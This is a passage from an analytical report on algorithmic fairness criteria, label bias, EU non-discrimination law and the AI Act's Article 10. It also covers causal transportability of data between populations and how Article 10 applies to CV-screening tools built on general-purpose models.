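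A regulator could accept small differences between groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR that satisfy the identity for two groups. They found 3,640 solutions when they required exact equality, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 when they allowed differences of up to ten points. When they allowed differences of up to five points, there were many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than about 20 points.

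The German and Portuguese base rates are at the edge of that range. If the Portuguese PPV stays at 70% and the FNR at 30%, and the German figures use the whole five-point tolerance, with a PPV of 75% and an FNR of 35%, the false positive rates are still about 9 points apart. A more accurate tool, with the same FNRs but a PPV of 85% in Germany and 80% in Portugal, has false positive rates of 11.5% and 7.5%, so all three differences are within five points.

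Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a method can be nearly fair only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. This does not contradict Bell and colleagues. The conditions tighten as the tolerance for unfairness shrinks to zero, and a tolerance of five points leaves a good deal of room for unequal base rates and imperfect prediction.

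But a fixed tolerance can allow large relative differences. Suppose the tool recommends few people and finds only 20% of suitable applicants in each country, with a PPV of 70%. Its false positive rates are then 8.6% for German applicants and 3.7% for Portuguese applicants. These are within five points of each other, but an unsuitable German applicant is 2.3 times as likely to be recommended as an unsuitable Portuguese applicant.

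For each of 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, Bell and colleagues also searched for a fair selection, meaning a list of people, at most 70% of them correct choices, that kept PPV, FPR and FNR close enough across groups. For loan defaults in Taiwan, where base rates were 21% for women and 24% for men, lists of every length worked. For diabetes in Bangladesh, where base rates were 90% for women and 45% for men, only lists of 5% to 10% of the patients worked. For a German-language exam in Ukraine, where base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, no list worked.

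The search used the true outcomes, so it shows that fair lists exist, but not that a model could find them from the information available beforehand. Combining characteristics makes the task harder, because the gap in base rates between groups such as rural girls and urban boys is at least as large as the gap between girls and boys overall.

### Objections to the criteria

Corbett-Davies and Goel see the impossibility theorems mainly as conflicts between flawed criteria. They recommend estimating each person's probability as accurately as possible and treating people with the same probability alike. This usually produces unequal error rates between groups, even when the estimates are perfect.

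Suppose CVs contain only enough information to sort applicants into two types, strong ones with an 80% chance of being suitable and weak ones with a 20% chance. If 300 of 600 German applicants and 100 of 600 Portuguese applicants are strong, the base rates are again 50% and 30%. A tool that recommends every strong applicant ignores nationality and is right 80% of the time for both groups. But it misses 60 of the 300 suitable Germans (20%) and 100 of the 180 suitable Portuguese (56%), and its false positive rate is 20% for Germans and 4.8% for Portuguese.

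Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Whether a cut-off is fair depends on how it treats people close to it, but an error rate averages over everyone on one side of it, including people far away. Error rates may therefore differ between two groups because the groups face different cut-offs or because the populations themselves differ.

Equalising false positive rates can do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending from the Broward County data, in which 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. If a court should ideally detain everyone whose risk is above 25%, the least harmful way to equalise the false positive rates is to use a cut-off of 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (Their text gives these two figures in the opposite order, but the explanation that follows only fits the order given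 here.) The court would then detain some white defendants while releasing black defendants with a higher risk. Making the predictions for black defendants barely better than chance would also equalise the rates, without helping anyone.

Calibration can also permit discrimination. If a bank scores borrowers only by neighbourhood, and black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated. But the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas.

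Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extended the argument in a longer paper with the same title. In their college admissions example, enforcing several popular criteria produces a class that is less diverse and less well prepared than one the college could have chosen without them. They add that the critique also applies to approximate criteria, which would cover the tolerances Bell and colleagues use.

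There are strong arguments against requiring a tool to have equal error rates, but weaker ones against treating unequal rates as a warning. Suitable Portuguese applicants, 56% of whom are overlooked, have a reasonable complaint even if the tool treats every strong CV alike. The company might respond by collecting information that better distinguishes suitable from unsuitable applicants, but it would have no reason to look for that information if it never measured the error rates.

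### Biased labels

The argument so far has assumed that the labels are correct. The CV-screening company's labels only show whom recruiters invited, and recruiters can be wrong about one group more often than another. Suppose 500 of every 1,000 applicants in each country are suitable. German recruiters invite all 500, but the recruiters who handle Portuguese applications overlook 40% of the suitable people and invite 300. The data then show base rates of 50% and 30%, as before, although the real rates are equal.

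Suppose also that a tool learns to predict the recruiters' decisions perfectly. When the company checks the tool against its labels, it finds no errors in either country, so the tool meets error-rate balance, predictive parity and calibration under the perfect-prediction exception. But the tool misses 200 of the 500 suitable Portuguese applicants and none of the suitable German ones. A complete record of every application would not reveal this, because the Portuguese applications would still be labelled with the recruiters' decisions.

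Label bias is common. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists arrest data from heavily policed neighbourhoods and medical records that omit diagnoses in people with poor access to care. In the COMPAS dispute, courts wanted to know who would reoffend, but the data recorded only who was rearrested. According to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), a model may predict a substitute label well but the true outcome badly if the errors in the substitute are not random. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) points out that many methods for correcting labels assume random errors, so they don't help here.

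A provider can sometimes choose to predict an outcome that is less exposed to bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, where the evidence of racial bias is weaker than for drug offences. A lender is better placed because a missed payment is the event it wants to predict. The CV-screening company could ask several recruiters to reassess a random sample of rejected Portuguese applications without seeing the original decision. If the recruiters would have invited many of these applicants, the labels are suspect.

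If the true outcome is unavailable, the provider can still ask how much label bias would change its conclusions. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) develops this kind of sensitivity analysis for calibration, predictive parity and error-rate balance. The analysis shows how a finding changes with the assumed level of bias, but that level has to come from outside the data.

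### What EU non-discrimination law requires

EU law adopts none of the four criteria. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) finds that the Act gives no metric for fairness, and older non-discrimination law doesn't either. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability and age. Country of residence is not on the list, so suppose instead that the two groups in the table are men and women, and that the tool recommends 50% of the men and 30% of the women.

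Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whatever the intention. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that such a disadvantage is lawful if the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) traces the idea of indirect discrimination to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected a high-school diploma requirement that kept black workers from promotion and had little to do with job performance.

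Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, comes closest to the question of disadvantage, because it compares how often each group gets the benefit. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reports that legal frameworks and practice widely rely on it where the correct decisions are unknown. But according to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), it neither establishes nor rules out discrimination. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring algorithms, says that a court could rule against a system that scores well on a fairness metric, and could accept a disadvantage that has an objective justification.

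PPV and the error rates matter when the company has to justify recommending fewer women. If the labels record real suitability, it can argue that fewer of the women who applied were suitable, though it must still show that a less harmful method would not suffice. If recruiters have been overlooking suitable women, the argument fails because the tool predicts the recruiters' decisions rather than suitability, much as the diploma failed to measure job performance. Label bias is therefore likely to matter more in court than the choice between criteria.

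The law also limits the remedies. If the company lowered the cut-off for women until it recommended equal shares, it would reject some men who scored higher than women it recommended. Those men might claim direct discrimination, and the company would need to keep its policy within the limited positive action that EU law allows.

The AI Act adds duties about data but few about results. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, identifies the search for biases under Article 10(2)(f) as the core provision. Meding argues that because this provision covers the data, metrics designed for a model's outputs do not apply to it directly. Article 15(4) addresses biased outputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after their release. The older law still governs the results of other high-risk systems, so a provider could satisfy Article 10 and still face a discrimination claim.

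A provider must also document its metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, but it chooses them itself. Meding warns of "fairness hacking", in which developers pick whichever metric makes their system look best. The company in the example could truthfully report equal PPV and equal FNR but leave out the 20-point difference in how often the tool recommends men and women. An authority would learn more from the full table of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, because that table is enough to compute every criterion except calibration.

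### Language models

The criteria require a yes-or-no decision, a known population and an outcome to check. A large language model (LLM) produces text for almost any purpose and often has none of these. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go further than the theorems above, arguing in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose LLM cannot be made fair across its many uses even by a single criterion.

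Part of their argument is that sensitive information is hard to remove from text. A lender can delete the column for sex from a table, but text reveals such information throughout. Suppose a sentence says that Alice grew up in Portugal and had an easy time on a trip to South America. Deleting the country would remove the likely reason the trip was easy, which is that she speaks Portuguese and visited Brazil. What should be removed also depends on the task, since a doctor may need to know a person's sex even though a lender may need to ignore it.

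Anthis and colleagues also argue that each population and use requires its own criterion and its own list of groups. Checking ten groups across 50 uses in 27 countries would require 13,500 sets of error rates, before any combinations of groups. Two models that are each fair may also form an unfair system, because fairness "does not compose". If the CV-screening company used one model to summarise applications and another to rank the summaries, it would have to test them together.

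This is a good argument against any general certificate of fairness. If someone asks an LLM how to roast coffee beans, there is no base rate or false positive rate to compare. But the argument is weaker when the model has a fixed use. Anthis and colleagues object that a text corpus has no identifiable target population, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that the corpus is representative. A company can still measure error rates, because it measures them on the people the finished tool assesses, whatever text the model learned from.

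Anthis and colleagues accept that evaluation for a specific context is possible and worthwhile. They also say that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new methods might overcome the difficulties. Meding's summary, that LLMs cannot yield fair outcomes at all, is therefore too strong. Anthis and colleagues mostly describe a limit on effort and on present methods, whereas the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also applies to any future method.

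Researchers have already measured fairness in fixed uses. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) examines LLMs that grade the work of call-centre staff. Across 13 dimensions of possible bias, it measures how often the verdict flips and how far the score moves when only a detail unrelated to work quality changes. Changing the models' instructions showed potential for improvement but did not fully remove the disparities. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends this kind of test because an LLM's answers vary with small changes in wording, which makes group statistics hard to collect and interpret.

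Swapping details can reveal that a model reacts to a name or nationality, but it does not replace the group criteria. The tool that recommended every strong CV would pass this test because it ignores nationality, yet it missed 56% of suitable Portuguese applicants and 20% of suitable Germans. The swaps may also be unrealistic. If a tester changes João to Johann but leaves a degree from Porto on the CV, the result is weak evidence of how the tool would treat a real German applicant.

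Question-and-answer benchmarks have a different weakness. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on questions that lacked the information needed for an answer, so "unknown" was correct. Most models usually chose it, and one measure of disparity between subgroups was close to zero for every model. On one of the two datasets, however, another measure was finite only for Llama-3, because the other models' favourable answers were too sparse and uneven across subgroups. The paper concludes that results from models that mostly decline to answer show little about how those models would treat people when they do decide.

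A company that builds its CV-screening tool on an LLM therefore has to test the finished tool on applicants from Germany, Poland and Portugal, with labels it has reason to trust. Chouldechova's identity applies to the tool's recommendations as it does to those of a simple formula. If the base rates differ and the tool makes false positives, the company must decide which differences in precision or error rates between the groups to accept.

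## When can data from one population serve another?

Suppose the CV-screening company wants to sell its tool in Austria, where it has no customers and so no recruiters' decisions to test against. Its 210,000 German applications may or may not work well there. Statisticians call the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on a distribution shift. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of when a result is transportable despite such a shift, meaning that a researcher can compute it for the new population from the available data and stated causal assumptions.

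### Three kinds of shift

Let x stand for the inputs, such as a CV, and y for the outcome, such as an invitation to interview. How often each combination occurs depends on two things, the mix of inputs and the relation between input and outcome:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

In a covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. Austria might have more applicants from hotels and fewer from car factories than Germany, while Austrian recruiters would judge any given CV the same way German recruiters would.

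In a label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. For example, flu causes the same symptoms in summer as in winter but is rarer. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a fever and 20% of other patients do. If half of all patients have flu in winter, a patient with a fever has an 80% chance of having it. If only a tenth have it in summer, the chance is 31%. A model trained on winter patients would therefore overestimate the chance of flu in summer.

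In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes. Austrian recruiters might value apprenticeships more than German ones do, so the same CV would have a different chance of success in each country.

A provider can correct for a covariate shift without any outcomes from the new population. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, give the formula, in which an asterisk marks the target population:

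error in the target = Σ (error on inputs x) × P*(x)

Suppose the tool is wrong about 8% of German university graduates and 13% of Germans with vocational training, and that 60% of the German applicants are graduates. Its error rate in Germany is then 10%. If only 20% of Austrian applicants are graduates, its error rate there should be 12%. The only Austrian figure the company needs for this estimate is the share of applicants who are graduates, but the estimate is right only if the tool is wrong as often about each type of Austrian CV as about the German equivalent.

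### Causal graphs and selection diagrams

Whether such a pattern will hold in another population depends on what produces it. A causal graph records assumptions about this, with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A missing arrow means that one variable is assumed to have no direct effect on the other.

Causal graphs distinguish observing a variable from setting it. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments, A and B. Doctors give A to the oldest fifth of patients, none of whom would recover under either treatment, and B to everyone else. With one choice of numbers for the example, 25% of the patients on B recover and none of those on A do. But if the clinic gave everyone A, 40% would recover, against 20% if it gave everyone B. Pearl's notation for these last two rates is P(y | do(x)),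 the probability of y when somebody sets x instead of merely observing it, which a randomised trial estimates directly.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, compare two populations by adding square nodes labelled S to the graph, which turns it into a selection diagram. An arrow from S to a variable means that the populations may differ in that variable's mechanism, the way its causes, recorded or not, determine its value. Without an arrow, the researcher assumes that the mechanism is the same in both populations. A researcher with no grounds for any such assumption has to draw an S arrow into every variable, and then nothing learned in one population helps with the other.

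### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim's main example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to use in New York, where people are older on average. The researchers know the effect of a treatment for each age group z in Los Angeles and the age distribution in New York. In the selection diagram, S points only to age. The derivation starts from an equation that is always true, because it just splits New Yorkers by age:

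P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x))

Treatment cannot change anybody's age, so the last factor is simply P*(z). And because no S node points to the outcome, people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, so the other factor equals its Los Angeles value. This gives the transport formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.3 for old people and 0.1 for young people. In a trial with 80% old participants, the average effect is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. If only 20% of the target population is old, the average effect there is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14, so applying the trial's average directly would overstate the benefit by 86%. Reweighting the trial's results for each age group by the target's age mix gives exactly the right answer, even though the trial's age mix is the reverse of the target's.

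The mismatch does reduce precision. Each of the few young participants gets a weight of four, and each of the many old ones gets a weight of a quarter. A trial of 1,000 people with this mix is about as precise as a trial of 308 people that matches the target, according to the formula for uneven weights that Bradley and colleagues used.

The formula works for any set of traits, as long as people with the same traits and treatment respond alike in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim call such a set S-admissible. Some differences between populations need no correction. If New Yorkers differ only in being more inclined to seek the treatment, the result is unaffected, because the trial assigned treatment at random.

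The weights change when the treatment affects z. If a drug works partly by lowering cholesterol, and New Yorkers' cholesterol responds differently to it, the right weights are the shares of New Yorkers taking the drug who have each cholesterol level, P*(z | x). This assumes that nothing else influences both who takes the drug and their cholesterol.

### Traits that stand in for other traits

Reweighting by the wrong trait can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the data from both cities include language proficiency but not age. Language proficiency is related to age but has no effect on recovery.

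Suppose that half of the people in Los Angeles are old, and that 80% of the old and 20% of the young are fluent in English. Half of the population is then fluent. The treatment's average effect is 0.26 among fluent people, most of whom are old, and 0.14 among the others, so it is 0.20 overall. In New York, 74% of people are fluent. This difference has at least three possible explanations, and each implies a different average effect in New York.

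| Why New York differs | Effect in New York |
|---|---|
| People learn English sooner, but the age mix is the same | 0.20 |
| More people are fluent, and it is fluency itself, not age, that makes the treatment work better | 0.23 |
| 90% of people are old | 0.28 |

Only the middle row matches the result of reweighting by fluency. We cannot determine which row is true by surveying fluency in New York. Pearl and Bareinboim make the stronger point that any data on the recorded variables that fit the diagram with unrecorded age also fit the diagram in which the recorded trait matters directly.

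Because age isn't recorded, a trial can also mislead when the two populations match on every recorded trait. Suppose instead that only 20% of New Yorkers are old, but exactly half are fluent, as in Los Angeles, because young people in New York learn English sooner. The trial population then matches New York's on fluency, the only recorded trait, but the trial gives an effect of 0.20 when the true effect in New York is 0.14.

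### Two worlds that no source data can tell apart

Sometimes no formula can give the quantity of interest from the available data. To prove this, a researcher describes two possible worlds in which all the data anyone could collect from the source are the same, and so is everything an observer could see in the target, but the quantity of interest differs. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) does this with equations, but a story about a training course can illustrate the idea.

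Half of the people in each population have a hidden trait. When people choose for themselves, those with the trait take the course and the others do not. In the source population, people find a job only if they take the course without having the trait or skip the course despite having the trait. The two worlds differ only in the target population. In World 1, people in the target find a job only if they have the trait and take the course, or lack the trait and skip the course. In World 2, everyone in the target finds a job whatever they do.

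| Share who find a job | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, people choose for themselves | 0% | 0% |
| Source, researchers assign the course at random | 50% | 50% |
| Target, people choose for themselves | 100% | 100% |
| Target, researchers put everybody on the course | 50% | 100% |

The first three rows contain all the available data, and they are the same in both worlds. Even with unlimited records from both populations and a perfect trial in the source, a researcher could not tell whether a compulsory course in the target would leave half of the people without a job. (The last line of Bareinboim and Pearl's proof swaps the two final figures, but their truth table gives them as shown here.) The problem arises because, in the selection diagram, S points to the outcome and a hidden cause influences both the course and the outcome.

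Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that decides every question of this kind. Given a selection diagram, it either returns a transport formula or finds a structure in the diagram, called an s-hedge, that proves no formula exists. They proved that the algorithm is complete, meaning that it never misses a formula. This guarantee depends on the diagram being correct. If the diagram lacks an S arrow that belongs there, the algorithm may return a wrong formula. The algorithm also ignores sample size. When it finds that no formula exists, this means none exists without further assumptions, and Pearl and Bareinboim note that researchers can sometimes go further by assuming, for example, that an effect is the same at every age.

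### Predicting without outcomes from the target

Machine learning researchers study a related problem, domain adaptation, in which a developer has labelled data from the source and only unlabelled data from the target. This is the company's position if an Austrian employer shares its applications but not its decisions. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions a developer needs. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), their theorems concern three:

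- Covariate shift: the same inputs lead to the same outcomes in both populations.
- Small divergence: the inputs look similar in both populations to the type of model in use. More exactly, any two models of that type disagree about nearly the same share of cases in each.
- A good joint model: some single model of that type has a low error in both populations.

Data from one population can serve another when the divergence between the two is small and a single model can perform well on both. Both conditions are necessary, and covariate shift, though it may seem a natural assumption, cannot replace either one.

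A developer needs small divergence because, if the source contains only young people and the target only old people, the source data cannot show which rule works for the old, even if some rule works for both. The need for a good joint model is less obvious. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, the source contains the odd ones and the target the even ones, and every odd number is a "yes" and every even number a "no". Covariate shift holds, since each number always has the same label. A simple model that can only draw a cut-off somewhere on the line cannot separate the two populations, so the divergence is small. But the model learns to answer "yes" everywhere and is wrong about every case in the target.

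More data only partly solves the problem. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that, even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required increases without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also shows that, in some settings, nearly all of that data can be unlabelled examples from the target population, which are usually cheap to collect.

These results concern worst cases, so they rule out a general guarantee that adaptation will work but do not show that it generally fails. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that readers have made too much of a hardness result by Ben-David and colleagues, because its proof does not cover the tasks that matter in practice, which are those that would be easy to learn without a shift. Without a general guarantee, a provider who relies on adaptation has to defend the particular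 assumptions behind it.

The theorems and the transport formula both require overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target must also occur in the source. If the trial had no young participants, the formula would need an effect for the young that nobody had measured. Trials often have this problem because they exclude many of the patients whom doctors will later treat. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes shifting the target population only on the traits where overlap is poor. A provider does something similar when it restricts a diagnostic tool to adults because it has no data on children.

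### Bounds when there is no exact answer

A researcher who can't determine the exact effect in the target population can still calculate a range for it. Suppose again that the trial included only old people, whose effect is 0.3, and that the target is 20% old. The effect on the young could be anything from −1 to 1, so the effect in the target is between −0.74 and 0.86, a range too wide to be useful. If the researcher assumes that the treatment doesn't harm the young on average and helps them no more than the old, the range narrows to between 0.06 and 0.30.

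*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this dependence on assumptions explicit with one number, Λ, which limits how far the outcomes of comparable people may differ between the trial and the target. When Λ is 1, these outcomes do not differ, and the ordinary transport result follows. As Λ grows, the range of possible treatment effects widens until it reaches the worst case. This lets readers see how strong an assumption a conclusion needs.

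Jalaldoust and colleagues applied the idea, which they call partial transportability, to the error of a prediction model in a population with no data. If the input and outcome are both yes-or-no, each person's outcome must respond to the input in one of four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the input, or the opposite. The shares of people of each type describe any mechanism that could link the two. The method searches all combinations of shares that reproduce the source data, holding the shares equal across populations wherever the diagram has no S arrow, and returns the largest error the model could have in the target population. For larger problems, they use neural networks to search.

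One simulation shows why the worst case matters. The outcome depended on ten recorded causes and one hidden factor. One marker tracked the hidden factor closely in both source populations but not in the target, and another was usually a copy of the outcome.

| Model uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and the first marker | 1% | 4% | 49% |
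| The ten causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The second marker only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

A developer who chose the model with the lowest error in the source population would get one that is little better than guessing in the target population. A model that uses only true causes is safe but much less accurate than one that relies on the second marker. That marker is an effect of the outcome, and it works because its mechanism is the same in every population. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore also propose a procedure that searches for the model with the smallest worst-case error.

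Others have used bounds to choose between actions. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) gives an algorithm that returns a lower and an upper bound for the probability of an outcome in the target. Park and Lee use such bounds to discard some actions before trying any. If one treatment can cure at most 40% of patients in the target and another will cure at least 50%, nobody needs to test the first.

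When the bounds are too wide, the developer can only collect data in the target population, though perhaps not much. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) considers systems made of several mechanisms, some of them shared with the source population. A developer can learn the shared mechanisms from the large source dataset and needs target data only for the others. The error from learning those others shrinks as the target dataset grows. For Austria, the company might need local data on how recruiters value apprenticeships but not on how people lay out a CV.

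All these ranges depend on the diagram, as the exact formulas do. A missing S arrow can make a range too narrow, and the calculation will not reveal the mistake.

### Fairness in a different hospital

Moving a model to a new population can also widen gaps in its accuracy between groups. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from 17 sites in two US states. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on other patients from the same sites and 12.86 points on 1,843 patients in Colombia.

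Each fairness criterion has its own requirement for carrying over to another population. The gap in demographic parity stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution in both places. The gap in error rates stays the same if this also holds separately for people with and without the condition. To check such requirements, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph with age and sex, the skin condition and the images, and tested for an S arrow into each. The test reweights the two datasets until the causes of a variable have the same distribution in both, then compares the variable's average between them.

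The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, with a median age of 44 against 40. Three of 27 conditions differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex. The images also differed. For instance, among women over 65 with one common type of growth, the median case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. So none of the requirements for fairness to carry over from one population to the other were met.

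Their second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on 80% of 17,641 patients from general units and kept back 10% for testing. They then tried it on 10,442 patients in heart units of the same Boston hospital. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 point to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the model served patients aged 45 to 64 badly in the general units and well in the heart units. An authority that looked only at the size of the age gap would have missed this change.

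### The dispute among epidemiologists

Medical researchers have debated these questions without reference to AI. In the 2013 article "Why representativeness should be avoided", the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman, John Gallacher and Elizabeth Hatch argued that a representative sample describes one population at one time, whereas scientists look for general causes. They argued that researchers learn more about causes from studies designed to control other influences. According to *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms*, they also argued that several unrepresentative samples, such as one for each age group, may reveal an effect that a single representative sample would hide.

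The journal published replies, most of them sympathetic. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, argued that representativeness is critical for measuring how common something is, but that a sound study of cause and effect can apply to very different people. Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, added that any sample represents a population that has already changed. They made an exception for studies that estimate an association in one particular population, because the strength of the association depends on how common the other causes are there. Lorenzo Richiardi, Costanza Pizzi and Neil Pearce agreed that representativeness is usually unnecessary, but thought it too strong to say that it always is.

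The journal's editors, Ebrahim and Davey Smith, were more critical in *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?* (2013). They pointed to a large American study of volunteers in which heavy drinkers had fewer strokes, although alcohol raises blood pressure. They suggested that heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are probably healthier in other ways than most heavy drinkers, while volunteers who drink little are more typical of light drinkers. They concluded that researchers should neither avoid representativeness nor adopt it uncritically.

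Later evidence supports the editors' worry. UK Biobank recruited 500,000 volunteers, only 5.5% of the people it invited. When researchers reweighted the volunteers to match the invited population, they found that nearly all of the associations they examined between pairs of demographic variables had been biased, and some changed sign. Chiolero (2026), who describes this work in *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, recommends that studies report how far their findings carry over to a named target population, instead of claiming to be representative.

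Prediction models are closer to the exceptions than to Rothman's rule. A CV-screening tool learns associations, including accidental ones, rather than general causes, and the company wants those associations to hold for particular applicants. The argument that science can do without representative samples therefore does little to justify a provider's use of unrepresentative data.

### What this means for Article 10

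A dataset can be good enough even if its proportions don't match the population's. The trial with 80% old participants gave the right answer for a population that was 20% old, because it covered both groups and the effect within each group was the same in the trial and the population. A rule requiring matching proportions would exclude this usable evidence. Matching proportions also don't guarantee a right answer, since the trial that matched New York on fluency, the only recorded trait, gave the wrong one. Article 10(4) requires data that take account of the setting of use, but matching proportions show only that the recorded traits match.

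A provider could instead list the ways the source and target populations may differ, as in a selection diagram, and give a reason for each difference it rules out. Some of these assumptions can be checked.

| Assumption | What could refute it |
|---|---|
| Inputs have the same mix in both populations | Unlabelled cases from the target |
| The same inputs lead to the same outcomes | Labelled cases from the target |
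| A treatment has the same effect on people with the same traits | Usually only a trial in the target |
| No unrecorded trait distorts the result | Nothing directly, though labelled cases may show that something is wrong |
| Future cases will resemble present ones | Nothing until they arrive |

Such checks can refute an assumption but cannot prove it. Suppose the tool predicts that Austrian recruiters will invite 30% of a group of 200 applicants. Chance alone would typically move the result by about 3 points either way. If the recruiters invite 20%, the assumption that they decide like German recruiters is almost certainly false. If they invite 27%, the company still cannot conclude that the assumption is true, because a real difference of 3 points could produce the same result. Schrouff and colleagues' test has the same limit, and it can also miss differences between distributions that have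 equal averages.

If the company has no Austrian decisions, it can support the assumption about recruiters only by argument. An authority can ask for the argument in writing and compare it with what people in Austrian recruitment say, but it cannot confirm the assumption from the 210,000 German applications, however carefully the company collected them.

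## How does the duty apply to a model built for no single purpose?

In the examples so far, the CV-screening company trained its tool on 300,000 applications that it could count and sort by country. Many companies would now build the same tool on a general-purpose model, a pretrained model that can serve many tasks and be built into other firms' systems. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The pretraining corpus of a large language model may run to trillions of words, none of which the CV-screening company chose. The company might then fine-tune the model on its own applications, or it might only write instructions for it.

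It is unsettled whether Article 10 applies to the pretraining corpus in either case. If it does, somebody has to decide which population the corpus of a model with thousands of uses should represent.

### Two readings of Article 10

On the broad reading, Article 10 covers the pretraining corpus as well as the company's own data. Paragraph 1 applies to high-risk systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data", and a tool built on a pretrained model arguably does so, whoever carried out the training. The definition of training data in Article 3, as given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also supports this reading, because it covers data used to train an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters". A CV tool built on a large language model may have hundreds of billions of parameters, most of them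 fitted mainly during pretraining. The broad reading also suits the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights. If a model has learned from its corpus to associate Portuguese names with low-paid work, an applicant in Porto suffers the same harm whether the company or its supplier collected the text.

On the narrow reading, Article 10 covers only the data that the company uses to fine-tune, validate and test its tool. The Act distinguishes models from systems. Recital 97 describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own, and the makers of general-purpose models have duties in a separate chapter. Paragraph 3 also measures datasets against the system's intended purpose, and the CV tool did not exist when the developer assembled the general-purpose corpus and trained the model on it.

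The two readings differ most over paragraph 6, which applies the data criteria only to the test data when a high-risk system is developed "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". On the narrow reading, a company that only writes instructions for an existing model falls under this rule, because it trains nothing. On the broad reading it does not, because developing the tool includes training the model inside it. Paragraph 6 would still serve a purpose on the broad reading because, as the European Commission explains, the Act also covers systems that apply knowledge and rules written by human experts, and these may involve no training.

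The table shows which data Article 10 would cover for each way of building the tool.

| How the company builds the tool | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Writes instructions for an existing model | Test data | Test data and pretraining corpus |
| Fine-tunes an existing model | Fine-tuning, validation and test data | The same, and the pretraining corpus |
| Trains its own model from scratch | All its data | All its data |

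Under the narrow reading, if the company fine-tunes the model on its 300,000 applications, it must show that they are sufficiently representative, which is hard because 70% of them come from Germany. If it discards them and relies on instructions, it only has to justify its test data, even though the tool's behaviour would then depend even more on a corpus that nobody has assessed for this purpose. The company could also paste 50 past applications into the instructions, along with the recruiters' decisions, as examples. These could influence the rankings considerably, but they fall outside the definition of training data because they are not used to fit the model's parameters.

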